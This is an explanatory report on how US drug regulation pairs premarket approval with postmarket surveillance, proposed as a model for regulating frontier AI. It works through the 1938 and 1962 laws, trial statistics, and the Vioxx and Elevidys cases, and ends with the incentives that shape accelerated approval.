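# Drug Approval and Later Surveillance as a Model for Regulating Frontier AI

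## How does drug regulation combine approval before sale with surveillance after it?

Governments regulate drugs by deciding which medicines a company may sell, for which patients and with what warnings. Most countries with a large drug industry divide this work into two parts. The first is premarket approval, which means a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved it. The second is postmarket surveillance, the collection and analysis of evidence about a product's harms once it is in general use. For medicines this is called pharmacovigilance, and it continues for as long as the drug is on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does both.

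A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. People compare such models with drugs for two reasons. In both cases, the maker knows far more about the product than anyone else does. In addition, *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of AI models, argued that AI developers in 2024 chose their own safety tests much as drug companies did in the 1930s.

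### How the US system arose

Until 1938 no federal law required a drug company to test whether a new product was poisonous. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt only with adulterated or mislabelled drugs, and only once they were on the market. In 1937 a Tennessee firm, the S.E. Massengill Company, wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors already used safely against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

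The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the recall, and with help from local officials they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons made. The agency could seize the product as misbranded because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine noted, the FDA would have had no authority to act.

Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to file an application with evidence of safety before distributing a new drug. The FDA could refuse the application, but if it did nothing for 60 days, the application took effect and the company could sell the drug.

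Accounts differ on whether the manufacturer or the FDA had the burden of proof under this law. According to the FDA's history, *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, the manufacturer had to prove safety. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority in the US Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), held that before 1962 the agency had to prove harm to keep a drug off the market. Both accounts can be true, because the company had to supply the evidence but the FDA had to justify any refusal within the time allowed. The review did stop some products. Ralph Smith, who ran the FDA's New Drug Branch, reported in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* (1956) that 7,365 of 10,350 applications had taken effect by January 1956, and that companies had withdrawn about 500 others, usually after the agency objected that the evidence of safety was inadequate.

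Thalidomide exposed a different gap in regulation, because almost nobody supervised the testing of unapproved drugs. Doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere gave this sedative to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it in the United States because the application lacked proper safety data. Americans still took it, because the company had given it to 1,200 doctors as an experimental product without the agency's knowledge. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) links 17 US births of deformed infants to the drug.

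The *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which Congress passed unanimously that October, changed the system in several ways at once:

- A company needed explicit approval. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, and silence no longer let a drug through.
- The company had to show that the drug worked as well as that it was safe. The law demanded "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts.
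- The government could require reports of animal tests before anyone tried a drug on people, and investigators had to seek their subjects' consent, with some exceptions.
- After approval, the company had to keep records of clinical experience with the drug and report to the government.

The effectiveness rule had little to do with thalidomide, because the problem with that drug was the harm it caused. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and extravagant advertising since 1959, and the thalidomide scandal led Congress to pass his bill. Congress also told the FDA to review the drugs it had cleared for safety alone since 1938 and judge whether they worked.

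### One drug's path to approval

Suppose a company has a compound that it hopes will relieve rheumatoid arthritis. The company first tests it in the laboratory and in animals, which takes between two and six and a half years according to the MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*. Because patients would take the drug for years, the animals must also take it for a long time. A general anaesthetic, which a patient receives once, needs much shorter studies.

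To give the compound to people, the company files an Investigational New Drug application containing the animal results, the manufacturing details, the plan for each trial and any earlier human data. An FDA team that includes a doctor, a statistician and a pharmacologist has 30 days to review it. The team can delay or stop the trial with a "clinical hold" if, for instance, the risk to volunteers is unreasonable. Holds are rare, and more often the reviewers send comments and the trial goes ahead.

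Trials then run in phases of increasing size. The FDA's *Step 3: Clinical Research* gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs of benefit and further side effects | About 33% |
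| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug benefits a specific group of patients | About 25–30% |

Multiplying those percentages together leaves six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1. The percentages are rough averages, but most candidates clearly fail. Trial sizes also vary a good deal, and the MSD Manuals put the upper end of phase 3 at 30,000 people.

If the arthritis drug gets through testing, the company applies for permission to sell it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, which compiles US agencies' rules, the FDA decides within 60 days whether the application is complete enough to review. After its review, the FDA sends either an approval letter or a "complete response letter", a refusal that explains what is wrong.

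The FDA recently changed how much evidence it expects before approving a drug. For decades it normally expected two adequate and well-controlled trials, although since 1997 the law had allowed it to accept one trial with other supporting evidence. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials made the single trial the default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). The supporting evidence can come from animal models, the biology of how the drug works, or other drugs of the same class. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

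The reviewers then weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. "Safety is a relative term," Smith wrote in 1956, explaining that his office would pass a drug it knew to be dangerous, with a toxic dose close to the effective one, if it saved or prolonged life and nothing safer did the same. An arthritis drug gets no such latitude, since patients already have other treatments. Reviewers therefore cannot judge safety without also judging effectiveness. A risk of liver damage that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a drug that holds back a fatal cancer.

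The FDA also approves our drug only for a particular indication, meaning a disease and a group of patients, such as adults with moderate to severe rheumatoid arthritis whom older drugs have failed to help. The label sets out the indication, the dose, the known side effects and the warnings, and by law the FDA must judge whether the drug is safe and effective under the conditions on that label. Doctors may still prescribe it for something else, but the approval doesn't cover that use, and the trials don't show that the drug is safe or effective for it.

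### What the regulator can do after approval

Our arthritis drug has now reached perhaps 3,000 people, whom the investigators chose and watched closely. On the market it will reach people who are older, sicker, pregnant or taking five other medicines. Smith thought ordinary use "usually a more severe test" than supervised trials, and some serious harms do come to light only years after approval. The FDA has these tools for finding such harms and acting on them:

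- Spontaneous reports are accounts of suspected side effects that doctors, patients or companies send in. They cost little and cover every drug on sale, and they can give rise to a safety signal, a pattern suggesting that a drug may cause a harm. They cannot settle the matter, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported or how many of the patients would have fallen ill anyway. The FDA also searches electronic health records for such patterns.
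- Postmarketing studies, or phase 4 trials, test a signal or fill a gap in the original evidence, typically with several thousand patients. The FDA requires some of them, and the company merely agrees to others.
- Restricted distribution programmes keep a dangerous drug available under conditions. Thalidomide itself came back this way: in 1998 the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy, on terms that included pregnancy tests and registration of patients.
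- Label changes tell doctors about a new risk, a lower dose or a group of patients who should avoid the drug. They work only if doctors read them and prescribe differently.
- A boxed warning is the strongest warning that the FDA puts on a label. A black border sets it apart at the top of the prescribing information, and the drug stays on sale.
- Withdrawal of approval ends legal sale. Companies often take a drug off the market themselves before the FDA completes the formal procedure.

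The facts of *Wyeth v. Levine* show that control over a drug's label is complicated. Wyeth sold Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug that causes gangrene if it enters an artery. The FDA had approved the injectable form in 1955. In 2000 a physician assistant in Vermont injected it directly into the vein of Diana Levine, a professional musician, instead of adding it to a drip. The drug reached an artery, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned of gangrene but not specifically about this method of injection, although the trial record included evidence of at least 20 similar amputations since the 1960s. Wyeth had submitted a revised warning in 1988, following the FDA's suggestions. The agency did not respond, and eight years later it told the company to keep the existing wording.

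Wyeth argued that FDA approval of the label shielded it from Levine's claim. The US Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that the manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times. FDA rules already let a company strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards, whereas the agency had no legal power to order a label change until 2007. Lawsuits are therefore a further check, and they can reveal company documents that a regulator never saw.

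### Who has to prove what

Before approval, the company must show that the drug is safe and effective for the stated use. If the evidence is too weak to tell, the FDA must refuse approval. The company cannot sell the drug until it is approved, so it has a strong incentive to produce good data quickly.

Formally, the company still bears the burden of proof after approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose; oral and written testimony; burden of proof* provides that at a hearing on withdrawal, whoever contests the withdrawal must prove that the drug is safe or effective. Under the 1962 law, the government could withdraw approval if new evidence left a drug's safety unproven, without having to show that the drug was dangerous.

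In practice, the FDA has to take the first step to withdraw an approved drug. It must notice a sign of a problem, gather enough evidence to justify a proceeding, notify the company and offer it a hearing. The drug normally stays on sale in the meantime. Delay therefore keeps a doubtful drug available to patients after approval, whereas before approval it kept the drug away from them. The 1962 law made an exception for an "imminent hazard to the public health", which allowed the Secretary of the department that oversees the FDA to suspend an approval at once and hold the hearing later. Congress barred the Secretary from delegating that power.

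The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which grew out of a workshop with former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, judged the FDA much weaker once a drug is in commercial use. That is expert opinion, not a measurement, but it is consistent with companies' incentives, since a company is freer to dispute the agency's demands once it no longer needs approval.

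### Early approval and the European system

Some patients cannot wait for a full set of phase 3 trials. Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases, based on a surrogate endpoint, which is a measure such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for what patients care about, such as longer life. The surrogate must be reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A tumour may shrink within months, while a difference in survival can take years to appear, so patients get the drug sooner but with less evidence that it helps them. In return the company must complete a confirmatory trial to show that the predicted benefit is real, and companies have not always done so on time. The drug is on sale in the meantime, so it matters more than in an ordinary approval who must act and when.

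The European Union divides these powers among several bodies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates most new kinds of medicine for the whole Union, drawing on experts from the national regulators, and makes a recommendation to the European Commission, which takes the legal decision. National authorities still approve many other medicines and share the work of surveillance. The EU can approve a medicine early through a conditional marketing authorisation, which is based on less complete data than usual and requires the company to supply the rest. This authorisation is valid for one year at a time, so the company must keep applying to renew it. An American accelerated approval has no expiry date and continues until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it.

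## Why are some serious harms found only after approval, and how long does it take?

A drug can pass every phase of testing and still be found, years later, to damage the heart or the liver, and much of the reason is statistical.

### What a trial of a few thousand people can miss

Suppose that 3,000 people take a new drug in its trials and none of them develops liver failure. The drug may still cause it. To see how large the risk could be, call the risk to each patient p. Each patient escapes with probability 1 − p, so all n patients escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to look for the risk at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no cases:

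(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of n patients has a given side effect, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is about 3/n.

For our 3,000 patients the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, so the trials cannot exclude a risk of that size. If a million people then took the drug, that risk would mean 1,000 cases of liver failure. The trials will probably miss rarer harms altogether. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 patients will develop liver failure. The company would have to give the drug to 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and one case would be weak evidence that the drug causes liver failure, because that patient might have fallen ill anyway.

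A rare illness at least attracts attention when it appears. An increase in a common illness is harder to spot, because some patients in every group will have it whether or not they take the drug. Suppose that 1% of the patients in a trial would have a heart attack in any case, and that the drug doubles this to 2%. The company compares patients on the drug with a control group, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% "power") while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of patients it needs in each group is:

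n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for the chosen false alarm rate and power. The middle bracket measures how much the two groups vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference between their illness rates. The trial needs about 4,600 people in total, and would still have a one in five chance of missing the doubling. If the drug instead gave 1% of patients an illness that is otherwise almost unknown, 300 people on the drug would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing a case. If the illness already affected 10% of patients and the drug raised that to 11%, each group would need about 14,700 people.

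Most trials are smaller and shorter than this. Yale researchers found that most pivotal trials, the ones that approval is based on, involved fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* (2017). A six-month trial will not reveal a harm that takes a year and a half to develop, however many people take part.

Investigators also often exclude patients who have other illnesses. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* compared the published trials of the arthritis drug rofecoxib with the records of people aged 65 and over in Western Australia. Patients with heart, brain-circulation or kidney disease had little opportunity to take part in the trials. Among the older Australians taking arthritis medicines in 2000, 68.8% also had prescriptions for heart or circulation drugs. The trials therefore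 provided little evidence about typical older patients, or about how rofecoxib acted alongside their other medicines.

### Vioxx

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is the best-known case of a drug whose harm emerged after approval. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx belonged to a newer class, the COX-2 inhibitors, which was meant to provide the same relief with less damage to the stomach. The FDA gave it a six-month priority review for that reason and approved it in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual pain.

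FDA staff later disagreed about what the agency knew at that point. Sandra Kweder, a senior official in its Office of New Drugs, told the US Senate in 2004 that the original safety data covered about 5,000 patients on Vioxx and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. David Graham, an epidemiologist in the agency's drug safety office, said in written testimony to the same hearing (2004) that before approval, a Merck trial called study 090 had found nearly seven times the risk of heart attack at a low dose. Both statements could be accurate if study 090 recorded only a few heart attacks, since a few extra cases can produce a large ratio in a small trial but be too few to notice in the pooled data.

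Merck then ran a much larger trial, VIGOR, to confirm that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the trial gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either 50 mg of Vioxx once a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and bowel problems, but more heart attacks. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports heart attack rates of 0.5% on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen. With about 4,000 patients in each group, those rates mean roughly 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen.

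Merck said naproxen had protected the heart, much as aspirin does. VIGOR could not show whether this was true because it had no placebo group. Kweder explained that people with rheumatoid arthritis would have suffered without pain relief and dropped out. The trial also excluded anyone taking low-dose aspirin for their heart, which may have affected the number of heart attacks. Still, to account for a fivefold difference by itself, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of every five heart attacks.

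The arguments went on for almost two years before the label changed. The Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004) includes a chronology by its chairman, Charles Grassley, and other accounts fill in the gaps:

- March 2000: Merck completed VIGOR, and in June it gave the results to the FDA.
- November 2000: the results appeared in a medical journal. *Failing the Public Health*, a critique of Merck and the FDA by the cardiologist Eric Topol, called the heart data in that article incomplete, partly because the trial's designers had not expected heart problems.
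- February 2001: the FDA's outside advisers on arthritis drugs met to discuss the heart risk.
- September 2001: the FDA sent Merck a warning letter about its advertising. CBS News quotes the letter's complaint that the campaign "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings".
- April 2002: the FDA approved a new label that described the VIGOR heart attacks and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose.

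The label also included reassuring data from a trial in Alzheimer's patients, in which Vioxx had shown no more heart risk than placebo after 14 months. Graham objected that the FDA had left the heart attack risk out of the label's "Warnings" section. He also said the label change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

Observational studies, which compare patients in ordinary care without assigning their treatment, gave mixed results. Graham cited one from 2002 that found twice the risk of heart attack at high doses, and another that found no protective effect from naproxen. Kweder replied that other studies had found no increase, and that researchers had difficulty accounting for smoking, high cholesterol and aspirin use. Graham's own study used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan in California, to compare Vioxx with its main competitor, Celebrex.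 The results, which he first reported in August 2004, showed 3.7 times the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death at high doses of Vioxx, and 1.5 times the risk at lower doses.

Clear evidence came a month later from APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial Merck was running to learn whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. In September 2004 the trial's safety monitoring board decided to stop it because patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than patients on placebo, with the difference starting at about 18 months. Naproxen could not explain this result, since nobody in the comparison group was taking it. Merck told the FDA on 28 September that it would withdraw the drug, and did so two days later, when about two million people were taking it.

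Estimates of the damage vary enormously because they start from different comparisons.

| Estimate | Basis | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| About 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the US (Graham) | Risk relative to Celebrex in the Kaiser records | Celebrex does not itself raise the risk |
| 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases in the US (Graham) | Risks seen in VIGOR and APPROVe | Ordinary users faced the same relative risks as trial patients, and naproxen gave no protection |
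| 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide (*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events*) | 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in APPROVe, multiplied by 80 million users | Everyone who ever took Vioxx ran the risk of someone in a long-term trial |

The global figure is probably much too high, because doctors also prescribed Vioxx for acute and menstrual pain, and many of those patients would have taken it only briefly. Graham called his own lowest figure extremely conservative. He thought that 30 to 40% of the patients in his higher range had died, which the Los Angeles Times (2004) converted into 26,000 to 55,600 deaths. His superior at the FDA disputed the estimates at the hearing. The version that Graham's team published in *The Lancet* estimated up to 140,000 US cases of serious coronary heart disease, according to FDAnews' *Up To 140,000 Serious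 Vioxx Cases Found by Controversial Graham Study*. The true number will stay uncertain because no method can identify which heart attacks Vioxx caused, but even the lowest US estimate is in the tens of thousands.

### How regulators find a safety signal

The decisive evidence on Vioxx came from trials, with support from health records. Spontaneous reports are poor at finding this kind of harm, partly because of how analysts search them.

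A regulator's database of these reports does not record how many people took each drug without trouble, so analysts cannot calculate a risk. Instead they ask whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Take an invented example:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |

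Liver failure accounts for 5% of the reports on the new drug (20/400) and 1% of those on all other drugs (2,000/200,000). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 5. A common rule of thumb is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are three or more cases, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. Our example would qualify as a safety signal.

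The ratio does not mean that the new drug makes liver failure five times as likely. It would also rise if the drug caused unusually little nausea or headache, because liver cases would then make up a larger share of the drug's reports. A news story can also raise it by prompting doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored.

Now suppose the reaction is a heart attack, which makes up 5% of reports on other drugs. If it makes up 8% of reports on the new drug, the ratio is only 1.6, below the usual threshold. Doctors may not even report it, because a heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis gives them little reason to suspect a painkiller. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events* lists poor detection of common illnesses and delayed harms among the main weaknesses of spontaneous reporting.

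The same paper cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. At that rate, if 20 patients suffered liver failure, the regulator might hear about one or two. If doctors under-reported every reaction to every drug equally, the ratios would stay the same, but many harms would still never reach the minimum number of cases. The reports that do arrive are often late or incomplete, and nobody has verified them.

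Health records can supply the missing denominator, the number of people who took the drug. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for searching such records. The system, Sentinel, began as a pilot and became fully operational in 2016. Health insurers and hospital networks keep their own data, run the FDA's queries and send back summary counts, so the agency can compare how often an illness occurs in people taking different drugs.

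Sentinel can also show that an apparent signal is misleading. After a new blood thinner, dabigatran, went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of severe bleeding. The agency used Sentinel's pilot system to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of the older drug, warfarin, and announced in 2012 that the bleeding rate did not appear to be higher. Doctors were probably more inclined to report bleeding from a new drug than from one whose dangers they had known for decades. But Sentinel depends largely on insurance claims, which contain little information about smoking or about aspirin that patients buy for themselves. Kweder had raised the same problem with the Vioxx studies.

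### Elevidys

Spontaneous reports work much better when the harm is rare, severe and quick to appear. Elevidys, made by the US company Sarepta, is a single-infusion gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that mainly affects boys and gradually destroys their muscles. The FDA first approved it in June 2023 for children aged four and five who could still walk, and a year later extended the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk.

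Acute liver failure then killed two patients who could not walk, one in March 2025 and the other in June, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*. In its safety communication that November, the FDA (2025) said both had raised liver enzymes and were hospitalized less than two months after the infusion. The agency had listed the deaths as a potential signal from its database of spontaneous reports for January to March 2025. Two deaths were enough to prompt action because liver failure is rare in young people and these cases followed soon after treatment.

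In June 2025 the FDA announced that it was investigating, and Sarepta suspended US supplies for patients who could not walk. In July, as Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Approves New Safety Warning and Revised Indication for ELEVIDYS* (2025) recounts, the FDA asked for a boxed warning and the company agreed. The new label took effect in November:

- It carried a boxed warning about serious liver injury and liver failure.
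- It restricted the indication to patients aged four and over who could still walk.
- It told patients to stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months after treatment.

The FDA also required Sarepta to follow 200 patients for at least a year and test their livers at set intervals. The study should give a better measure of milder liver injury, but it can establish little about liver failure. Even if none of the 200 patients develops liver failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5%, on its rate.

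The restriction was still in force in late 2026. Sarepta (2026) reported third-quarter Elevidys revenue of $83.5 million and blamed the narrower label for lower sales. It had also presented early results from a separate study of ways to reduce the liver risk. Sarepta has been testing whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, makes the treatment safer for patients who cannot walk. In its second-quarter results, the company said it expected to finish enrolling patients in that study by the end of 2026 and to have 12-week data early in 2027.

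The first death came about nine months after the wider approval, and the new label came eight months after that. This was fast compared with Vioxx. But unlike a painkiller, which patients can stop taking when a warning appears, a gene therapy infusion cannot be reversed.

### How often serious problems emerge, and when

To measure how common late discoveries are, researchers have followed whole groups of drugs from the day of approval. The best-known study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), covered all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 and tracked them until February 2017. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new or strengthened boxed warnings, and FDA safety communications, which are public notices about a risk.

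Of the drugs studied, 71 (32%) had at least one safety event after approval. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and for half of the affected drugs it was between 2.5 and 6 years. Drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of safety events, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.21. Rates were also higher for psychiatric drugs, biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) and drugs that the FDA approved close to its review deadline.

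Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and only three were withdrawals. One of the withdrawn drugs, Bextra, was a COX-2 inhibitor like Vioxx and left the market because of heart risks. The FDA had approved it in November 2001, 17 months after receiving the VIGOR results.

In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues extended the work to 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. They wanted to know whether the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which strengthened surveillance and allowed the FDA to demand new safety studies after approval, had made a difference. Among drugs approved before the law took effect, 20.7% had a safety action within five years, compared with 14.4% of those approved afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the drugs that did have an action within five years,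 however, the median delay fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The study could not show that the law caused the shorter delay, since much else about drug development changed over those two decades.

The results depend heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* and *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covered drugs for rare diseases, both counted ordinary changes to a label's warnings and reported a much higher share.

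| Drugs | What counted | Share affected | Time to first event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 new drugs, 2001–2010 (Downing and colleagues) | Withdrawals, boxed warnings, safety communications | 32.0% | Median 4.2 years |
| 560 new drugs, 2001–2019 (Doernberg and colleagues) | The same kinds of action | 23.2% | Median 3.1 years before the 2007 law and 1.8 after it, for actions within five years |
| 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | The same, plus ordinary new warnings | 69.2% | Median 2.2 years |
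| Orphan drugs, 1999–2018 | Any safety change to the label | 69.2% | Not comparable |
| The same orphan drugs | Boxed warnings or suspension from sale | 14.5% | Average 4.0 years |

Only six of the 52 cancer drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. Among the orphan drugs, 31 had a serious event, but for 23 of those the FDA only strengthened an existing boxed warning. The only drug suspended was Iclusig, which can cause life-threatening blood clots. It came off the market in 2013 and returned two months later because its benefits outweighed the danger for a narrow group of patients.

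Some harms take far longer than four years to emerge. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study which found that half of new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's introduction. That study estimated a 20% chance that a drug would receive a new boxed warning or be withdrawn over 25 years.

### Did approval fail, or did surveillance work?

People drew opposite lessons from the finding that a third of new drugs had later safety problems. Joseph Ross, a Yale professor and one of Downing's co-authors, took it as a caution against the Trump administration's push for faster approvals. Caleb Alexander, who co-directed a drug safety centre at Johns Hopkins University, said it showed the value of surveillance, and he asked what the right number of late discoveries would be. In *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*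 (Brennan, 2017), Downing said the study could not answer that question, but he thought it might be possible to find the problems sooner.

Counting safety events cannot show which of these views is right, because more warnings could mean either more dangerous drugs or more attentive regulators. It helps to ask whether a practical trial could have found the harm before approval, and how quickly the company and the regulator acted once there was evidence.

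No practical trial could have found very rare harms before approval. Detecting a 1-in-10,000 reaction requires a trial of 30,000 people, which few drugs could support. When surveillance finds such a harm after approval, it is working as intended.

Many late warnings also concern risks that doctors already knew something about. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that boxed warnings for this large class of biologics emerged at a rate of 3.4% a year. In most cases, the label had already carried an ordinary warning about the same problem, typically for more than three years. Boxed warnings about a risk absent from the label emerged at only 0.9% a year. In the other cases, the FDA changed its judgment of how serious the risk was.

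The FDA expects to learn more after approval. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 new drugs approved from 2009 to 2012, or 88%, came with at least one study that the company had to carry out afterwards. Such studies may test a suspected risk, examine the drug in children or confirm a benefit, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. They can protect patients only once the company completes them. The FDA seems to require them for the right drugs. In Doernberg and colleagues' analysis of more recent approvals, drugs with a study required under the 2007 law had their first safety action in about a third of the time other drugs took. Either the studies found problems early or the FDA had correctly guessed which drugs would have them.

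Vioxx is much harder to defend as a success for surveillance. Kweder told the Senate that its withdrawal "resulted from FDA's vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". But she also said that Merck had begun the trials to explore new uses for the drug, such as preventing polyps. The FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers*, by contrast, described the trials as a search for more data on heart attacks and strokes. The agency did insist that Merck monitor heart risk in them, and that monitoring revealed the harm. Yet nobody ran a large trial designed mainly to test whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, even though VIGOR's results had raised that possibility in 2000.

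With Vioxx, slow action after approval did more harm than the lack of a longer trial beforehand. The drug was on sale for about 64 months, and the FDA had the VIGOR results for the last 51 of them. Most of the exposure to the drug came in that period, while Merck and the FDA were arguing over the results. A longer placebo-controlled trial before approval might have revealed the risk, but it would have delayed the drug by a year or two.

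That experience is a reason to act faster on early signals, but evidence before approval is still just as important. Vinay Prasad, then a cancer specialist at Oregon Health and Science University, told KFF Health News in 2017 that safety and efficacy before marketing were the one place not to cut corners. Nine years later, as a senior FDA official, he co-wrote the policy that made a single pivotal trial the default. A single trial can be large, so the policy does not necessarily reduce the number of people who take a drug before it goes on sale. If it halved that number, from 3,000 to 1,500, the largest risk that the trials could miss would double, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

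## When a drug is approved early on condition, does the missing evidence arrive?

Ordinary approval leaves some doubt about harms that are rare or slow to appear. Accelerated approval also leaves doubt about whether the drug helps patients, and the FDA relies on the company to find out while selling it.

### How the bargain works

In the late 1980s the only approved drug for HIV was AZT, which prolonged some patients' lives but caused severe anaemia and could not control the virus for long. NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* describes a 1988 protest at the FDA's headquarters, where activists demanded more HIV drugs, faster. The second drug, didanosine, reached the market in 1991 by a new approach. Instead of waiting to see whether patients lived longer, researchers measured whether the drug raised counts of CD4 cells, white blood cells that the immune system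 needs and HIV destroys. The manufacturer already had two trials under way and agreed to withdraw the drug if they failed. The trials confirmed the benefit in less than a year, and in 1992 the FDA wrote the approach into regulation.

The programme has since shifted from infectious diseases to cancer. Infectious diseases accounted for 65% of accelerated approvals in its first ten years, and cancers for 83% between 2012 and 2021, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022). All four authors worked for the drug company Amgen.

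For a cancer drug, the process usually goes like this:

1. The company gives the drug to a small group of patients and measures how many of their tumours shrink. Often there is no control group. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, found that 161 of 230 US accelerated approvals for cancer rested on such "single-arm" trials, and just over half of those had fewer than 100 participants. Tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so the company can credit the drug when they do. It cannot do the same for survival, because nobody knows how long these patients would have lived without the drug.
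2. The FDA decides whether the shrinkage is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. If it approves the drug, it agrees with the company on a confirmatory trial and on dates for the trial's plan, completion and final report.
3. The company sells the drug while it runs the trial, which normally compares patients on the drug with patients on an older treatment. If the work falls behind, the FDA may agree to later dates.
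4. If the FDA accepts that the results confirm the benefit, it converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails or drags on, the agency can ask the company to give up the approval or start proceedings to withdraw it.

A drug can go through these steps several times, once for each indication. In 2022, NPR counted more than 30 accelerated approvals for Merck's cancer drug Keytruda, although 16 were changes of dose. Most studies of the programme therefore count approvals or indications, which outnumber the drugs.

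### Why the trial may be slow

Before approval, every month of delay costs the company sales. After a conditional approval, the company is already selling the drug, and the confirmatory trial could end those sales, so a company with doubts about its drug has a reason to delay the trial. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year, and the company thinks there is a 40% chance that the trial will fail and force the drug off the market. If the trial does fail, finishing it a year later brings in an extra year of sales, so the expected gain from the delay is 0.4 × $200 million, or $80 million. A good result would secure the approval and could support a wider indication, which gives a company that is confident in its drug a reason to finish sooner.

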